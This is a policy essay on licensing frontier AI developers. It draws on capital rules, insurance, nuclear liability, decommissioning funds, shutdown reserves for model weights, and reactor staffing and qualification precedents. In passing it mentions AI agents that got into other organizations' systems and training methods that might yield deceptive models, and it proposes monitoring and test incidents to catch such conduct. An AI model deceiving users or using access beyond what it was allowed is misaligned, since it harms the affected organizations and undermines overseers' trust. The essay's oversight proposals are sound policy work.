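When a borrower stops paying, the loan loses value and the bank's owners lose money without a court having to intervene. AI harm falls mostly on other people, and it costs the developer money only if somebody sues successfully, a regulator imposes a fine, or customers leave. A frontier developer whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital may well expect to pay nothing. Bank capital rules avoid this uncertainty about payment, which can make a capital requirement useless in the safeguard example.

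Failure also means something different for a bank than for an AI developer. A bank's insolvency is most of the harm that regulators want to prevent. An AI developer can go bankrupt without hurting anybody except its investors, and it can do enormous harm while highly profitable. Even perfect evidence that capital prevents bankruptcy would therefore not show that it makes AI development safer.

The leading developers are also far richer than any minimum that a legislature is likely to set. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about 16 times the $5 billion in the example, so in theory Anthropic should already buy every safeguard like the $50 million one. But some safeguards cost much more. If delaying a release by three months would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business and cut the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, the delay would pay for itself only if the developer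 had at least $200 billion at stake. The failing grade for SpaceX's xAI also suggests that wealth does not guarantee a safety team.

Some possible harms would cost more than any company is worth. Suppose a $500 million precaution would lower the probability of a $2 trillion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would save society $2 billion in expected harm. But a developer with $100 billion can lose only that much, so the precaution would save it only $100 million, and it wouldn't take it. The developer would need $500 billion at stake to break even on the precaution, and a capital requirement that high would amount to a ban. If a disaster killed most people, there would be no courts to order payment.

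A capital requirement would still affect smaller companies. It might deter a thinly funded start-up from training a dangerous model and hoping it causes no harm, the situation Shavell's model describes most accurately. It would also exclude careful start-ups and university laboratories, which provide some of the competition and research that large developers don't.

Measuring capital would also cause problems. A rule based on book value could have penalized Anthropic this year for accounting losses on its convertible notes, because such losses reduce capital on paper. Many of a developer's assets would also be worth least when victims need compensation. A model has no resale value if the authorities have just banned it after an accident, though chips and data centres keep some.

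### Compulsory insurance

The law can instead require a company to insure the harm that it couldn't pay for itself, much as it requires drivers to carry insurance. Suppose the company with $1 billion has to insure the other $9 billion. A fair premium equals the insured amount times the probability of an accident, which is about $180 million a year without the safeguard and $90 million with it. The safeguard saves the company $90 million in premiums and $10 million in its own expected losses. The total equals the $100 million that society gains, so the company buys the safeguard.

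Compulsory insurance also excludes fewer small companies than an asset minimum does. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever precautions anyone takes. The government would need an asset minimum of 50 to keep out people whose gain is smaller than the expected harm. Compulsory cover of 100 also keeps them out, but admits anyone who can afford the premium of 10.

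These advantages depend on the insurer being able to see how careful the company is. If it can't, it charges about $180 million with or without the safeguard. After paying that, the company has only about $820 million left to lose, so the safeguard is worth $8.2 million to it, compared with $10 million without insurance. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset minimum when insurers can observe care, but either may be better when they can't.

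Insurers can check whether a frontier developer encrypts its model weights, much as they inspect sprinklers in a warehouse. They would find it far harder to judge whether a training method produces models that deceive their users, since developers can't reliably tell either. They also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

So far the insurance industry has been trying to limit its exposure to AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can absorb a loss of $400 million or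 $500 million at one company, but not one faulty model that causes 10,000 losses at the same time. Anthropic's warning to its investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a severe incident is consistent with this concern.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay out when an AI product performs worse than its maker promised. Such policies cover frequent, limited losses that an insurer can learn to price. A law that required $10 billion of catastrophe cover today would probably either shut down every developer that couldn't find an insurer or lead to policies with so many exclusions that they covered very little.

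### Nuclear insurance and shared liability

The nuclear industry had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when American insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the government at first promised to pay up to $500 million more. The industry has since taken over most of that burden. The owner of a large reactor now buys $500 million of insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they run, plus a small surcharge, in yearly instalments. With more than 90 reactors, the two layers provide over $15 billion of cover.

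The second layer costs almost nothing until an accident happens, and no company has to set the money aside in the meantime. This layer has never been needed. Claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71 million, which the first layer covered.

A pool of AI developers could be much larger. If five companies each promised $20 billion after a disaster, victims could draw on $100 billion without any insurer having to price the risk beforehand. However, sharing the cost weakens each member's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose the five split the cost of the $10 billion accident equally. The company that could prevent it would have only $2 billion at stake, so the safeguard would be worth $20 million to it, and it wouldn't spend the $50 million. In this respect the pool is worse than leaving a rich developer to pay for its own accidents.

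But the other four members gain $80 million from that safeguard, so they have good reason to insist on it. American nuclear companies police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after Three Mile Island to inspect and grade their plants. They surely feared stricter regulation as well as sharing the cost of another company's accident. An AI pool would need similar power to inspect its members, or a rule that the company at fault pays a larger share. Developers guard their methods, though, and would be reluctant to let competitors inspect them.

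Another weakness of the nuclear system is that the act limits the industry's liability to the size of the two layers, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about any harm beyond that. Victims or taxpayers would therefore bear most of the loss from a $100 billion accident, and reactor owners have no financial reason to prevent the last $85 billion of it.

Several proposals from 2024 adapt these ideas to AI. Cristian Trout argued for copying the nuclear model fairly closely, with strict but limited liability for frontier developers, backed by compulsory insurance. The law professor Gabriel Weil would add punitive damages. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. The developer would then pay for the risk of harms too large for any company to compensate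 afterwards, while it and the courts still exist. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts' estimates for AI differ enormously.

### Choosing a figure

Anyone setting a minimum should start from a harm for which a court would probably make the developer pay, and leave catastrophes to other rules. Damage that an AI agent does to another company's computers is a reasonable candidate because the victim is easy to identify and can afford lawyers. Suppose such an incident could cost $2 billion, the developer has an 80% chance of having to pay, and a $10 million monitoring system would cut the yearly probability of an incident by one percentage point. The developer would need at least $1.25 billion at stake for the system to be worth buying. These inputs are guesses, but a legislature can debate each of them separately, which it couldn't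 do with a round number like Korea's 8 billion won.

The largest developers could easily meet a minimum of that size, but it would matter for subsidiaries and new companies, so the rule has to prevent owners from keeping their money outside the licensed company. The simplest method is to apply the requirement to the whole corporate group and make the parent company guarantee the licensee's debts to victims. Shavell discusses this kind of extended liability as an alternative to asset minimums, and notes that it works best when the party with the money can see how careful the other is, which a parent company usually can.

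The regulator should let a developer meet the requirement with insurance where insurers will sell it. Capital can disappear quickly, so the regulator should check the developer's capital every quarter and set a warning level well above the minimum. A developer that has already fallen below the minimum may have no money left to guard its model weights, and ordering it to close won't provide any.

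## Securing money for safe operation and shutdown

A reactor's fuel stays dangerous after the owner stops selling electricity, so somebody has to pay for cooling, guards and eventually demolition, even if the owner is bankrupt. Model weights pose a similar problem, because a thief can still copy them after the company that trained them has run out of money. The fear of losing their capital encourages owners to be careful, but a licensee also needs money it can spend on safety work in bad years and on an orderly shutdown.

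American nuclear regulators have used two methods to secure money for safe operation and shutdown. Before licensing a plant, they check that the owner can afford it, and they make the owner build up a separate fund for dismantling it. They have kept the fund requirement but have tried several times to weaken or abolish the check, because they could never show that it made plants safer.

### How the financial test began

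The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the regulator ask for whatever financial information it considered appropriate. Brock (2015), in *Public Interest Comment on The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Draft Regulatory Basis*, suggests that Congress adapted the wording from earlier laws, such as the Radio Act of 1927. A financial test made sense for radio because two stations can't share a frequency in the same area, so licensing a company that couldn't afford to build its station would waste the frequency. Companies rarely compete for reactor licences in this way, so the test needed another justification.

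In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the first US nuclear regulator, required applicants to be "financially qualified" but didn't define the term. In 1968 it specified that applicants must either have the money or show "reasonable assurance" of getting it. For an operating licence, the sum had to cover at least five years of running the plant, plus the cost of shutting it down and keeping it safe afterwards.

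Staff hardly examined these figures until the 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed left many utilities short of money. Licensing hearings then often included disputes over finances. In 1978, after one such dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had succeeded the first regulator, ordered a study of whether finances were related to safety.

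*Generic Issue of Financial Qualifications* (Denton, 1979) reports that NRC staff asked the agency's inspectors for any case in which a utility had harmed safety to save money, and the inspectors knew of none. But the inspectors checked only a sample of the work at each plant, so the staff couldn't rule out such cases and thought an independent check on applicants still had some value.

### Why electric utilities became exempt

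In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped its financial review for electric utilities, although most of the government bodies and individuals who commented had opposed this. It had first argued that utilities could recover the cost of safety from their customers and that nobody had demonstrated a link between finances and safety, but the final rule relied only on the second argument. In 1984 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Scalia, sent the rule back because that argument would apply to every applicant and so couldn't justify exempting only utilities.

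The commission tried again that September, restoring the review for construction permits and exempting utilities only when they applied to operate a finished plant. This time it relied on how states set electricity prices. State regulators set a price that covers a utility's reasonable costs plus a return for its owners. If a new safety rule costs $20 million a year and the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the price rises by a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and customers pay it because they have no other supplier.

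The NRC could find no clear statement of why the old test had been thought to improve safety, according to the text of the rule, which Wright (1984), an NRC lawyer, sent to a party in a Pennsylvania licensing case. The commission supposed that the drafters "must have intuitively concluded" that a company short of money would be tempted to take shortcuts. It also reasoned that running out of money isn't a hazard in itself, because the licensee can stop operating and would have to. The test had established only that money would be available and did not check whether anyone spent it on safety.

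To find evidence on prices, the commission's staff interviewed state regulators and analysed a national survey of them. The staff found one case, in which Arkansas had refused a request for what the utility called safety costs.

Opponents sued again and lost. They argued that a utility might not ask for the money, might not get it, or might spend it on something else. Bork (1986), in *Coalition for the Environment v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, answered that the test had never required certainty. Bork also accepted treating construction differently. Utilities pay for construction by selling bonds, and they often can't charge customers for a plant until it runs, so a half-built plant is much riskier to finance than a finished one.

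The exemption therefore depends on customers being unable to switch suppliers. A frontier developer's customers can move to a competitor at short notice, and no state commission will raise the developer's prices to pay for a larger security team. In this way developers resemble "merchant" plants, which sell electricity at market prices and were never covered by the exemption. When states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) recognized that guaranteed cost recovery had been the main reason for the 1984 rule.

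### Whether money problems make plants less safe

A year later L. Joseph Callan (1998), who ran the NRC's staff, told the commissioners in *Update of Issues Related to Nuclear Power Reactor Financial Qualifications* that earlier staff studies had found no strong correlation between a plant's spending and its safety performance. Many plants had cut their costs and still earned excellent safety ratings, while some of the biggest spenders had poor ones. Callan repeated a view common at the agency that efficient plants are often safe.

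Money may still matter for safety despite such a result. Suppose a well-run plant spends $100 million a year, and a badly run one spends $150 million because inspectors keep ordering repairs. The plant that spends more is less safe, but cutting its budget would make it even more dangerous. A comparison of spending levels can also miss an effect that occurs only at the few plants making the deepest cuts.

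A Nuclear Regulatory Commission team that assessed the Maine Yankee nuclear plant in 1996 concluded that "economic pressure to be a low-cost energy producer" had limited the resources available for repairs and some improvements. Inspectors found similar signs at Millstone in Connecticut and at other plants. Operators worked around faulty equipment, backlogs of temporary fixes grew, training results got worse, and violations became more frequent.

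Callan noted that some of these cuts happened while states still regulated prices. The opponents of the 1984 rule were therefore right that a utility could be entitled to recover the cost of a repair and still not make it. But a few troubled plants aren't enough to establish how often financial pressure has this effect, and poor managers might have neglected the repairs whatever their budget.

Competition provided a better test, because many plants passed from regulated utilities to merchant companies with no guaranteed income. In 2013 NRC staff reported that nine utility plants, but no merchant plants, had fallen into a category for serious safety problems since 2000. If merchant companies had run 40% of the plants throughout, the chance of that result by luck alone would have been about 1%. But the buyers may have chosen the better plants, merchant companies aren't necessarily short of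 money, and the NRC's safety ratings don't measure finances.

Catherine Hausman dealt with the first of those problems in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). Companies had bought about half of America's commercial reactors from regulated utilities. Hausman compared the change in safety at those reactors after the sale with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any fixed difference between the two groups, such as buyers having chosen plants that were already safer. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved. One likely reason is that a merchant plant earns nothing while it is shut, so its owner has a strong incentive to avoid faults that would shut it.

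A frontier developer may not have that interest. OpenAI's sales did not stop when its agents got into other organizations' systems. Hausman's result also concerns a change of owner and incentives, and many of the new owners were large, financially healthy companies, so it is little evidence about a licensee close to bankruptcy.

The evidence on financial strain comes from airlines, which have enough accidents and near misses to count. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller carriers. This supports the 1968 intuition that financial strain makes operation less safe better than anything the NRC collected about reactors. It also suggests monitoring a company's profits over time, since a check at licensing would miss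 a later decline.

### The long attempt to relax the test

In 2012, companies planning new merchant plants complained about the test because lenders wouldn't commit billions of dollars to a plant without a licence, and the NRC wouldn't license a plant without evidence of the money. Staff proposed several changes, including abolishing the test or replacing it with the looser one the commission used for companies that handle nuclear material, which need only "appear" to be financially qualified. Under the looser test, an applicant would submit a financing plan and get its licence on condition that it showed it had the funds before starting to build.

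The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Options for Merchant (Non-Electric Utility) Plant Financial Qualifications* (2014) records the votes and reasons of the five commissioners, all of whom supported some version of the licence condition. Under the existing rules, a company could keep a licence for years before building anything, by which time the review of its finances would be worthless. Commissioner Magwood thought financial reviews were a poor predictor of success, but none of the five would abolish them outright. Commissioner Apostolakis knew of no in-depth study of whether finances affect safety, and Magwood asked staff to consider one, as the commission had first suggested in 1984.

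The commissioners disagreed about financial oversight after licensing. Chairman Macfarlane wanted staff to investigate whether long periods of financial difficulty lead to safety problems, and to use the findings to plan inspections. Commissioners Svinicki and Ostendorff opposed any continuing financial review of operating plants because they trusted inspectors to find bad conduct, whatever its cause.

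When the NRC asked for public comments in 2015, Brock recommended abolishing the test. A company's finances when it applies are a poor guide to its finances once the plant runs, because it will have spent enormous sums on construction by then. Lenders also judge those finances more carefully than a regulator can. Opponents can litigate even an easy test. In one dispute over a mobile phone licence in Portland, Maine, the parties argued for more than a decade about missing details in a letter of credit, though nobody seriously doubted that the company could pay.

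Brock's point about lenders is convincing for judging whether a company can finish building something, but weaker for judging safety, because lenders care about being repaid. xAI, for example, had wealthy backers but no evident safety team.

Staff sent the commissioners a draft of the relaxed rule in 2018, and all three commissioners in office rejected it in July 2022. Baran explained in *Financial Qualifications Requirements for Reactor Licensing* that circumstances had changed since staff drafted it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Qualifications Requirements for Reactor Licensing* (2022) closed the project and passed the question to the people writing Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors.

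The looser test is in Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the commission declined to make the same change to the older rules, Parts 50 and 52. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional, so a company can in effect choose its financial test by choosing which rules to apply under.

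In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and in July 2026 the commission proposed rewriting much of Parts 50 and 52. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists decommissioning funding among the subjects covered. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. As of December 2026, the NRC still applies a test whose value it first questioned in 1978, alongside a weaker one. It has never done the study that might have justified either test.

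### Funds for dismantling a reactor

A decommissioning fund pays for dismantling a plant, which somebody will have to do however carefully the owner ran it and even if the owner is bankrupt. The case for the fund therefore doesn't depend on any theory about behaviour.

Callan's paper describes how the funds worked in 1998. Every owner had to certify how it would pay for decommissioning. A formula in the regulations set a minimum amount, which the owner had to update every year. The simplest option was to pay into an outside trust over the plant's life, but the owner could also use insurance or a guarantee. Five years before the planned closure, it had to submit a preliminary cost estimate and adjust the fund to match. By the time it filed its plans after closure, it needed either the full amount, counting expected investment earnings, or a guarantee for that amount.

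Paying gradually works only if the plant operates for as long as planned. An owner that pays $20 million a year towards an $800 million bill will have the full amount after 40 years, ignoring interest. If the plant closes after 25 years, the fund is $300 million short and the plant is no longer earning money. The NRC decided case by case how owners should make up such shortfalls.

Callan identified another gap, which matters more for AI. A merchant company might own nothing but one reactor. During a long outage, it could run out of money for basic safety and still be unable to use its decommissioning fund, because the rules reserved the fund for decommissioning and restricted when the company could make large withdrawals. The NRC might then have to order the plant to close permanently to release the money. In 1984 the commission had argued that a company without money would stop operating,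 but Callan's staff doubted that the period between stopping and decommissioning would go smoothly.

### A shutdown reserve for a frontier developer

California, New York and Illinois don't require AI developers to set aside money for shutting down. A failing developer would probably lose its security engineers early, because competitors would want to hire them. In a bankruptcy, the people in charge normally have to raise as much money as they can for creditors, and the model weights may be the company's most valuable asset. Meanwhile, customers would still be running agents on the developer's models, with fewer people watching for misuse.

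A protected reserve could pay for the work that has to continue. Its size is the monthly cost of that work multiplied by the number of months it will take. If the work takes 18 months and costs an average of $15 million a month, the reserve is $270 million. Both figures are assumptions, and the cost would not be spread evenly:

| Period | What the reserve pays for | Cost per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
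| Months 1 to 6 | Security, monitoring and a limited service while customers move elsewhere | $35 million | $210 million |
| Months 7 to 18 | Guarding stored weights and records, with no service | $5 million | $60 million |
| All 18 months | | $15 million on average | $270 million |

Most of the money would pay for the computing needed to serve customers. If the developer switched off its service on the first day, guarding the weights for 18 months would cost only $90 million. A regulator concerned only with theft could therefore set a much smaller reserve, which would also be enough for a laboratory with no customers.

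Deleting the weights immediately would be cheaper still, but it would destroy evidence that investigators might need after an incident and an asset that belongs partly to the creditors. It could also cut off a hospital or a power company without warning. Finding every copy, including those on research clusters, would take staff and time.

For the leading developers, $270 million is trivial. Anthropic earned that much in about a day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up would find it harder, since training a leading model cost somewhat over $100 million in 2024 and the reserve would cost more than the training. It could instead buy a bank guarantee for the full amount, which would cost $5.4 million a year at an assumed fee of 2%. Banks are used to estimating the chance that a company will fail, so they could price the guarantee much more easily than insurers can price the risk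 of an AI catastrophe. A promise from the developer's parent company would be less useful, because the two might fail together.

The developer should fund the whole reserve before it trains its first model under the licence. A reactor's owner can save towards a planned closing date, but an AI company could collapse in its second year. An independent trustee should hold the money, under terms that protect it from the developer's other creditors.

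The terms for releasing the money are harder to write. To avoid the gap that Callan described, the trustee should be able to pay for security as soon as the developer misses a payment, without waiting for a bankruptcy court or a decision to close permanently. But a struggling developer might then use the reserve to keep competing for a few more months. The licence could prevent this by banning all new training after any withdrawal until the developer refills the reserve.

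A regulator also needs warning that a developer is in financial trouble. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Information Requirements for Applications To Renew or Extend the Term* (2004) describes staff checking the *Wall Street Journal*, the trade press and companies' public filings for signs such as layoffs. This was possible because most owners of power reactors published accounts. Owners of research reactors publish much less, so the commission kept a formal review at licence renewal for them, and in some cases it found weaknesses that it would otherwise have missed. Anthropic now publishes its results every quarter, but a developer that isn't listed on a stock exchange would have to send its accounts to the regulator.

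A shutdown reserve doesn't protect safety work at a company that is having a bad year. The nuclear test requires merchant applicants to project five years of costs and income, but such projections would be nearly useless for a business whose revenue in one quarter exceeded that of the previous two combined. A licence could require the developer to keep the next 12 months of its safety budget in a separate account and top it up every quarter. The developer should need the regulator's consent to move any money out, because Maine Yankee's repairs and OpenAI's Superalignment team both suffered while their companies had money for other things.

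### Who could hold the weights

Keeping the weights secure requires both money and somebody to take charge of them when the developer can't. For the first few months, the best custodian is probably the developer's own security team, because it knows where the copies are. The team would work for an administrator whom the regulator appoints, and the reserve would have to include bonuses large enough to make its members stay.

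The cloud company that hosts the weights already has the hardware and guards a custodian needs, but it may also be one of the developer's largest creditors, an investor in it, or a competitor with its own models. Another frontier developer would have the right skills but an even stronger temptation to study the model. Competitors could jointly own a custodian, as nuclear companies jointly run their inspection body, but outsiders might reasonably suspect that the owners would prefer the model never return to the market.

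A government laboratory could protect a model from foreign spies better than most companies could. But the government might use the model itself for surveillance or cyberattacks, without the developer's restrictions. Commercial escrow firms, which store software in case its supplier goes bankrupt, have less to gain from misusing a model, but they would need far stronger security to keep foreign intelligence agencies from stealing it.

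Splitting control of the model's weights among several organizations would reduce the need to trust any one of them. A cloud company could store the encrypted weights while five other organizations each held part of the key, with any three parts enough to decrypt them. A single dishonest organization could then not run or sell the model, and the weights could still be recovered if one or two parts of the key were lost. This works only once the service has stopped, because the weights have to be decrypted while the model is answering customers.

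The licence should also limit who can obtain the weights next. A buyer of a nuclear plant needs the NRC's approval, and in 1998 the law barred the commission from licensing any foreign-controlled company. A similar rule for AI would let an administrator sell the weights only to a company with its own frontier licence, and delete them if no such buyer appeared within the 18 months. It would also have to stop the developer's staff from publishing the weights as they leave, so the administrator should take over the passwords and release systems on the first day. This will work only if the developer has named a custodian in its licence application and rehearsed the handover while it still had the staff to do it.

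## Setting staffing levels and qualifications

A shutdown reserve can pay security engineers, but it can't train them or authorize them to shut systems down. A licence therefore has to address staffing directly, and a minimum headcount, such as Korea's rule of eight technical staff, leaves most of the problem unsolved. A developer could employ 200 skilled safety researchers and still have nobody on duty when an alert arrives at night. The person on duty might also not understand the alert, or might need a vice-president's permission to act on it. The number of staff, their training and their authority are therefore separate questions, and the evidence on each comes from different sources.

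### How many people one post takes

Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about 5.25 people, because a week has 168 hours and someone on a 40-hour contract works about 32 productive hours after leave, sickness and training. For three such posts, the company has to employ 16 people, or 17 if it runs three shifts a day that overlap by half an hour for handovers. Korea's eight people could keep one post filled continuously, but not two.

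The answer depends heavily on the assumption that each person works 32 productive hours a week. If extra training cuts this to 28 hours, each post needs six people and three posts need 18. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects companies to state this assumption openly, as a "utilisation factor". Under ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), a company should also carry out a formal risk assessment when somebody in a safety role is away for more than four weeks.

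### The American control-room crew

Before the Three Mile Island accident, an American reactor needed one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator, who can direct other operators, on site or on call. Afterwards the NRC wanted a senior operator in the control room at all times except during cold shutdown. NRC staff concluded that each site would need two senior operators, so that the shift supervisor could still walk around the plant.

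The 1983 rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets a minimum crew of two senior operators and two operators on every shift for a site with one operating reactor. NRC's *Conditions of licenses* also requires a senior operator in the control room and another licensed person at the controls. By the arithmetic above, staffing a crew of four takes 21 people. Under the NRC's guidance, a site should have enough licensed staff for five shift rotations, which would be 20.

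An inspector can check this rule at any hour by counting the operators present. But the table assumes a large water-cooled reactor, and NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) acknowledges that the table could require too many or too few operators at a plant with a different design.

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, planned to run up to 12 of them from one control room. According to the NRC evaluation reproduced in NuScale Power (2021), a literal reading of the rule would have required a licensed person at the controls of each reactor. NuScale first proposed a crew of six, then proposed a crew of three after tests with six went well.

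To justify the smaller number, NuScale put two trained crews through three demanding scenarios in a control-room simulator. The scenarios covered accidents, faults in several reactors at once and the loss of many displays. Observers recorded whether the crews finished each task in time, how heavy their workload was, and whether they understood what the plant was doing. Both crews met every criterion. NRC staff checked that the simulator was realistic and that nobody had leaked the results of pilot tests to the participants.

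Six successful runs are weak evidence on their own. A crew that mishandled one such event in ten would still get through six without a failure 53% of the time. The reactors' design was the stronger argument, because they cool themselves and need no operator action for 72 hours after any accident they are designed to withstand. The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), relied on both the runs and the design when they endorsed the crew of three. ACRS's *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) also recommends adding an independent engineer while the first plant starts up. It warns that operators might come to trust the computer displays too much, and calls for drills in which the displays fail partially and confusingly.

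Under Part 53, the NRC's optional new licensing rules, this kind of demonstration replaces the table. The applicant proposes a crew and justifies its size with an analysis of the work, and the NRC approves the plan as part of the licence.

### The British duty to justify the organization

In Britain, Licence Condition 36 requires the company to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation, and to control any change to its organization that may affect safety. The standard licence conditions set no crew size. The European code of practice also requires "enough" without giving a number, but the British regulator has explained in much more detail what counts as adequate.

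Each company has to draw up a nuclear baseline, a record of every role that could affect nuclear safety, with the number of people and the skills each role needs. Managers can't just list the existing staff and call them adequate. The baseline has to include roles below supervisor level, including maintenance workers and the people who write safety cases. One person may hold several roles if they have the time, but nobody may both carry out an activity and oversee it.

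ONR's inspection guide, *LC 36*, states that the people in post must realistically be able to do the work, so filling the posts is not sufficient. Inspectors also look for signs that a company is unwilling to pay for safety, such as persistent shortages, late maintenance and improvements that are never staffed.

The control on changes is the more original half of the condition. Before reorganizing, the company has to classify the change by its importance for safety and justify it in writing, and ONR can order the company to halt it. The guide warns against "salami slicing", in which managers make a large cut through a series of small ones that each look harmless.

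When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, it didn't have to justify the decision to anyone outside the company. Under a version of Condition 36, it would have had to explain in writing who would take over the team's work, and a regulator could have told it to wait. Researchers had been gradually leaving before then, which should also have triggered a review.

The British method's weakness is that it depends on an experienced regulator. ONR's inspectors can compare a proposed baseline with decades of experience at similar plants. An AI regulator would have no such experience at first and, like the American meat inspectors, could end up able to check only that a plan exists. A fixed number is cruder but harder to dispute. It would make sense to fix the number for the few posts that must always be staffed and to require a justified baseline for everything else.

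### Which AI posts need continuous cover

Most safety work at a frontier developer, including designing tests and writing safety cases, can wait until morning. Round-the-clock staffing is worth its cost where harm can grow within hours and a person on duty could stop it.

| Post | What the person can do immediately | When somebody must be on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | Suspend agents and cancel their access to other systems | Whenever agents are running, including in training and tests |
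| Protecting model weights | Close accounts and block transfers | Always |
| Stopping misuse by customers | Block a customer or switch off a feature | While the service is open |

With one person in each post, this requires 16 people. A developer with offices in California, London and Singapore could cover the posts using only day shifts. It would need just as many people, but would find it easier to hire good ones.

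One person per post may not be enough, and the developer should have to show that its staffing level is sufficient, as NuScale did. It can do this on its real systems, at much lower cost than NuScale. A regulator could plant a harmless test incident at a random hour, such as an agent that tries to use a password it shouldn't have, and measure how long the shift takes to notice and stop it. A team that mishandled one incident in ten would have only about a 0.2% chance of handling 60 tests in a year without a failure. The regulator should plant some of the incidents in training runs and internal tests, where OpenAI's monitoring had gaps.

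### The degree that senior operators never needed

Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident blamed the operators' training, among other things. One of the NRC's first responses was to put a technical advisor with an engineering degree or the equivalent on every shift. It then considered requiring degrees for senior operators too. In May 1986 it published an advance notice of a rule that would require a bachelor's degree in engineering or physical science from anyone applying for a senior operator's licence after 1 January 1991.

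The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hoped that operators with degrees would be better at diagnosing unfamiliar accidents, but the evidence for this was poor. A panel of advisers had recommended against a degree requirement in 1982, fearing that it would make performance worse. In 1984 NRC staff acknowledged that no empirical evidence showed whether graduates did better in emergencies. Battelle, a research institute, found in 1985 that much of the knowledge operators needed was at college level, but added that specialised training might also provide it.

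Utilities had meanwhile broken the job down into tasks and worked out what each one required. ACRS (1987) reported that these analyses had not shown that a degree was necessary, and that nobody had given the committee a technical reason for requiring one. One member, who had an engineering degree and a senior operator's licence, added that a degree shows that someone is intelligent enough to take the training, but not that they have mechanical understanding, logical reasoning or a suitable temperament.

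Of the 200 letters the commission received about the notice, 195 opposed it. Many opponents thought the rule would reduce experience in the control room, because graduates would leave shift work for daytime jobs. KMC, Inc.'s *Survey of Operators, Shift Senior Operators and Shift Technical Advisors* (1986) found that 46 of 49 people interviewed at six plants opposed the rule, and 42 expected high turnover. However, a group of utilities had commissioned the interviews, and the answers weren't entirely consistent, since 13 of the 19 operators who planned to get a degree said they would stay on shift themselves.

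The NRC still proposed a formal rule in December 1988, with an alternative that would apply only to shift supervisors. Bishop, Cook, Purcell & Reynolds (1989), a law firm acting for eight utilities, answered that the commission had ignored its own record and that a court would find the rule arbitrary. In August 1989 the NRC withdrew the proposal and issued a policy statement encouraging education instead. The NRC's *Issue 134* records that no new requirements resulted.

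The commission was probably right to withdraw the rule, but the record doesn't prove that degrees are useless. The opponents' predictions about turnover were no better tested than the commission's hopes about accidents. By 1987, 28% of senior operators had degrees, up from 17% in 1980, so researchers could have compared plants with many graduates to plants with few.

The NRC did keep a degree requirement for engineering support. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a plant licensed under Part 53 must give its operators access to someone who knows the plant and has a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. That person doesn't have to be on site. The NRC thus requires demonstrated skill from the operators and general knowledge from the adviser who helps with problems no procedure covers.

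### Examining a skill that has no profession

American reactor operators demonstrate their skill in a written examination and an operating test, usually in a simulator that copies their own control room. Unlike a physics degree, which lasts for life and isn't tied to a particular plant, the resulting licence is valid for only one facility, and an operator who stops doing the job can't automatically return to it (eCFR, *Conditions of licenses*).

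But an examination helps only if it tests the right things. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, yet the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that even the senior operators were unprepared for anything so confusing. According to an NRC study, the commission also called the agency's training standards "shallow".

AI safety has no settled curriculum, and a degree rule would exclude people it shouldn't. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to establish the study of what happens inside neural networks, has no university degree. An examination is possible without a settled profession as long as examiners know the right answer to each question, which they do for some of the work:

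- Shutting down. The candidate has to suspend a misbehaving agent, cancel its passwords and find any copies, on the company's real tools and against the clock.
- Reading agents' records. The candidate searches long logs for misconduct that the examiners have planted.
- Criticising a safety case. The examiners remove a piece of evidence or insert a false step, and the candidate has to find the gap.

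The examiners can calculate how well such a test separates strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose it contains ten planted cases of misconduct and the pass mark is eight. Someone who normally spots 90% of cases will pass 93% of the time, while someone who spots half will pass about 5% of the time. The examiners would also have to count false alarms, or a candidate could pass by flagging everything.

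Nobody can yet test whether a person can tell if a training method will produce a deceptive model, because the examiners don't know the answer either. For that work, a regulator could ask only for a record of relevant research and for reviewers who disagree with one another. The skills that can be tested will also go out of date quickly. An AI qualification could be tied to one company's tools, as a nuclear licence is tied to one plant, and renewed when those tools change substantially.

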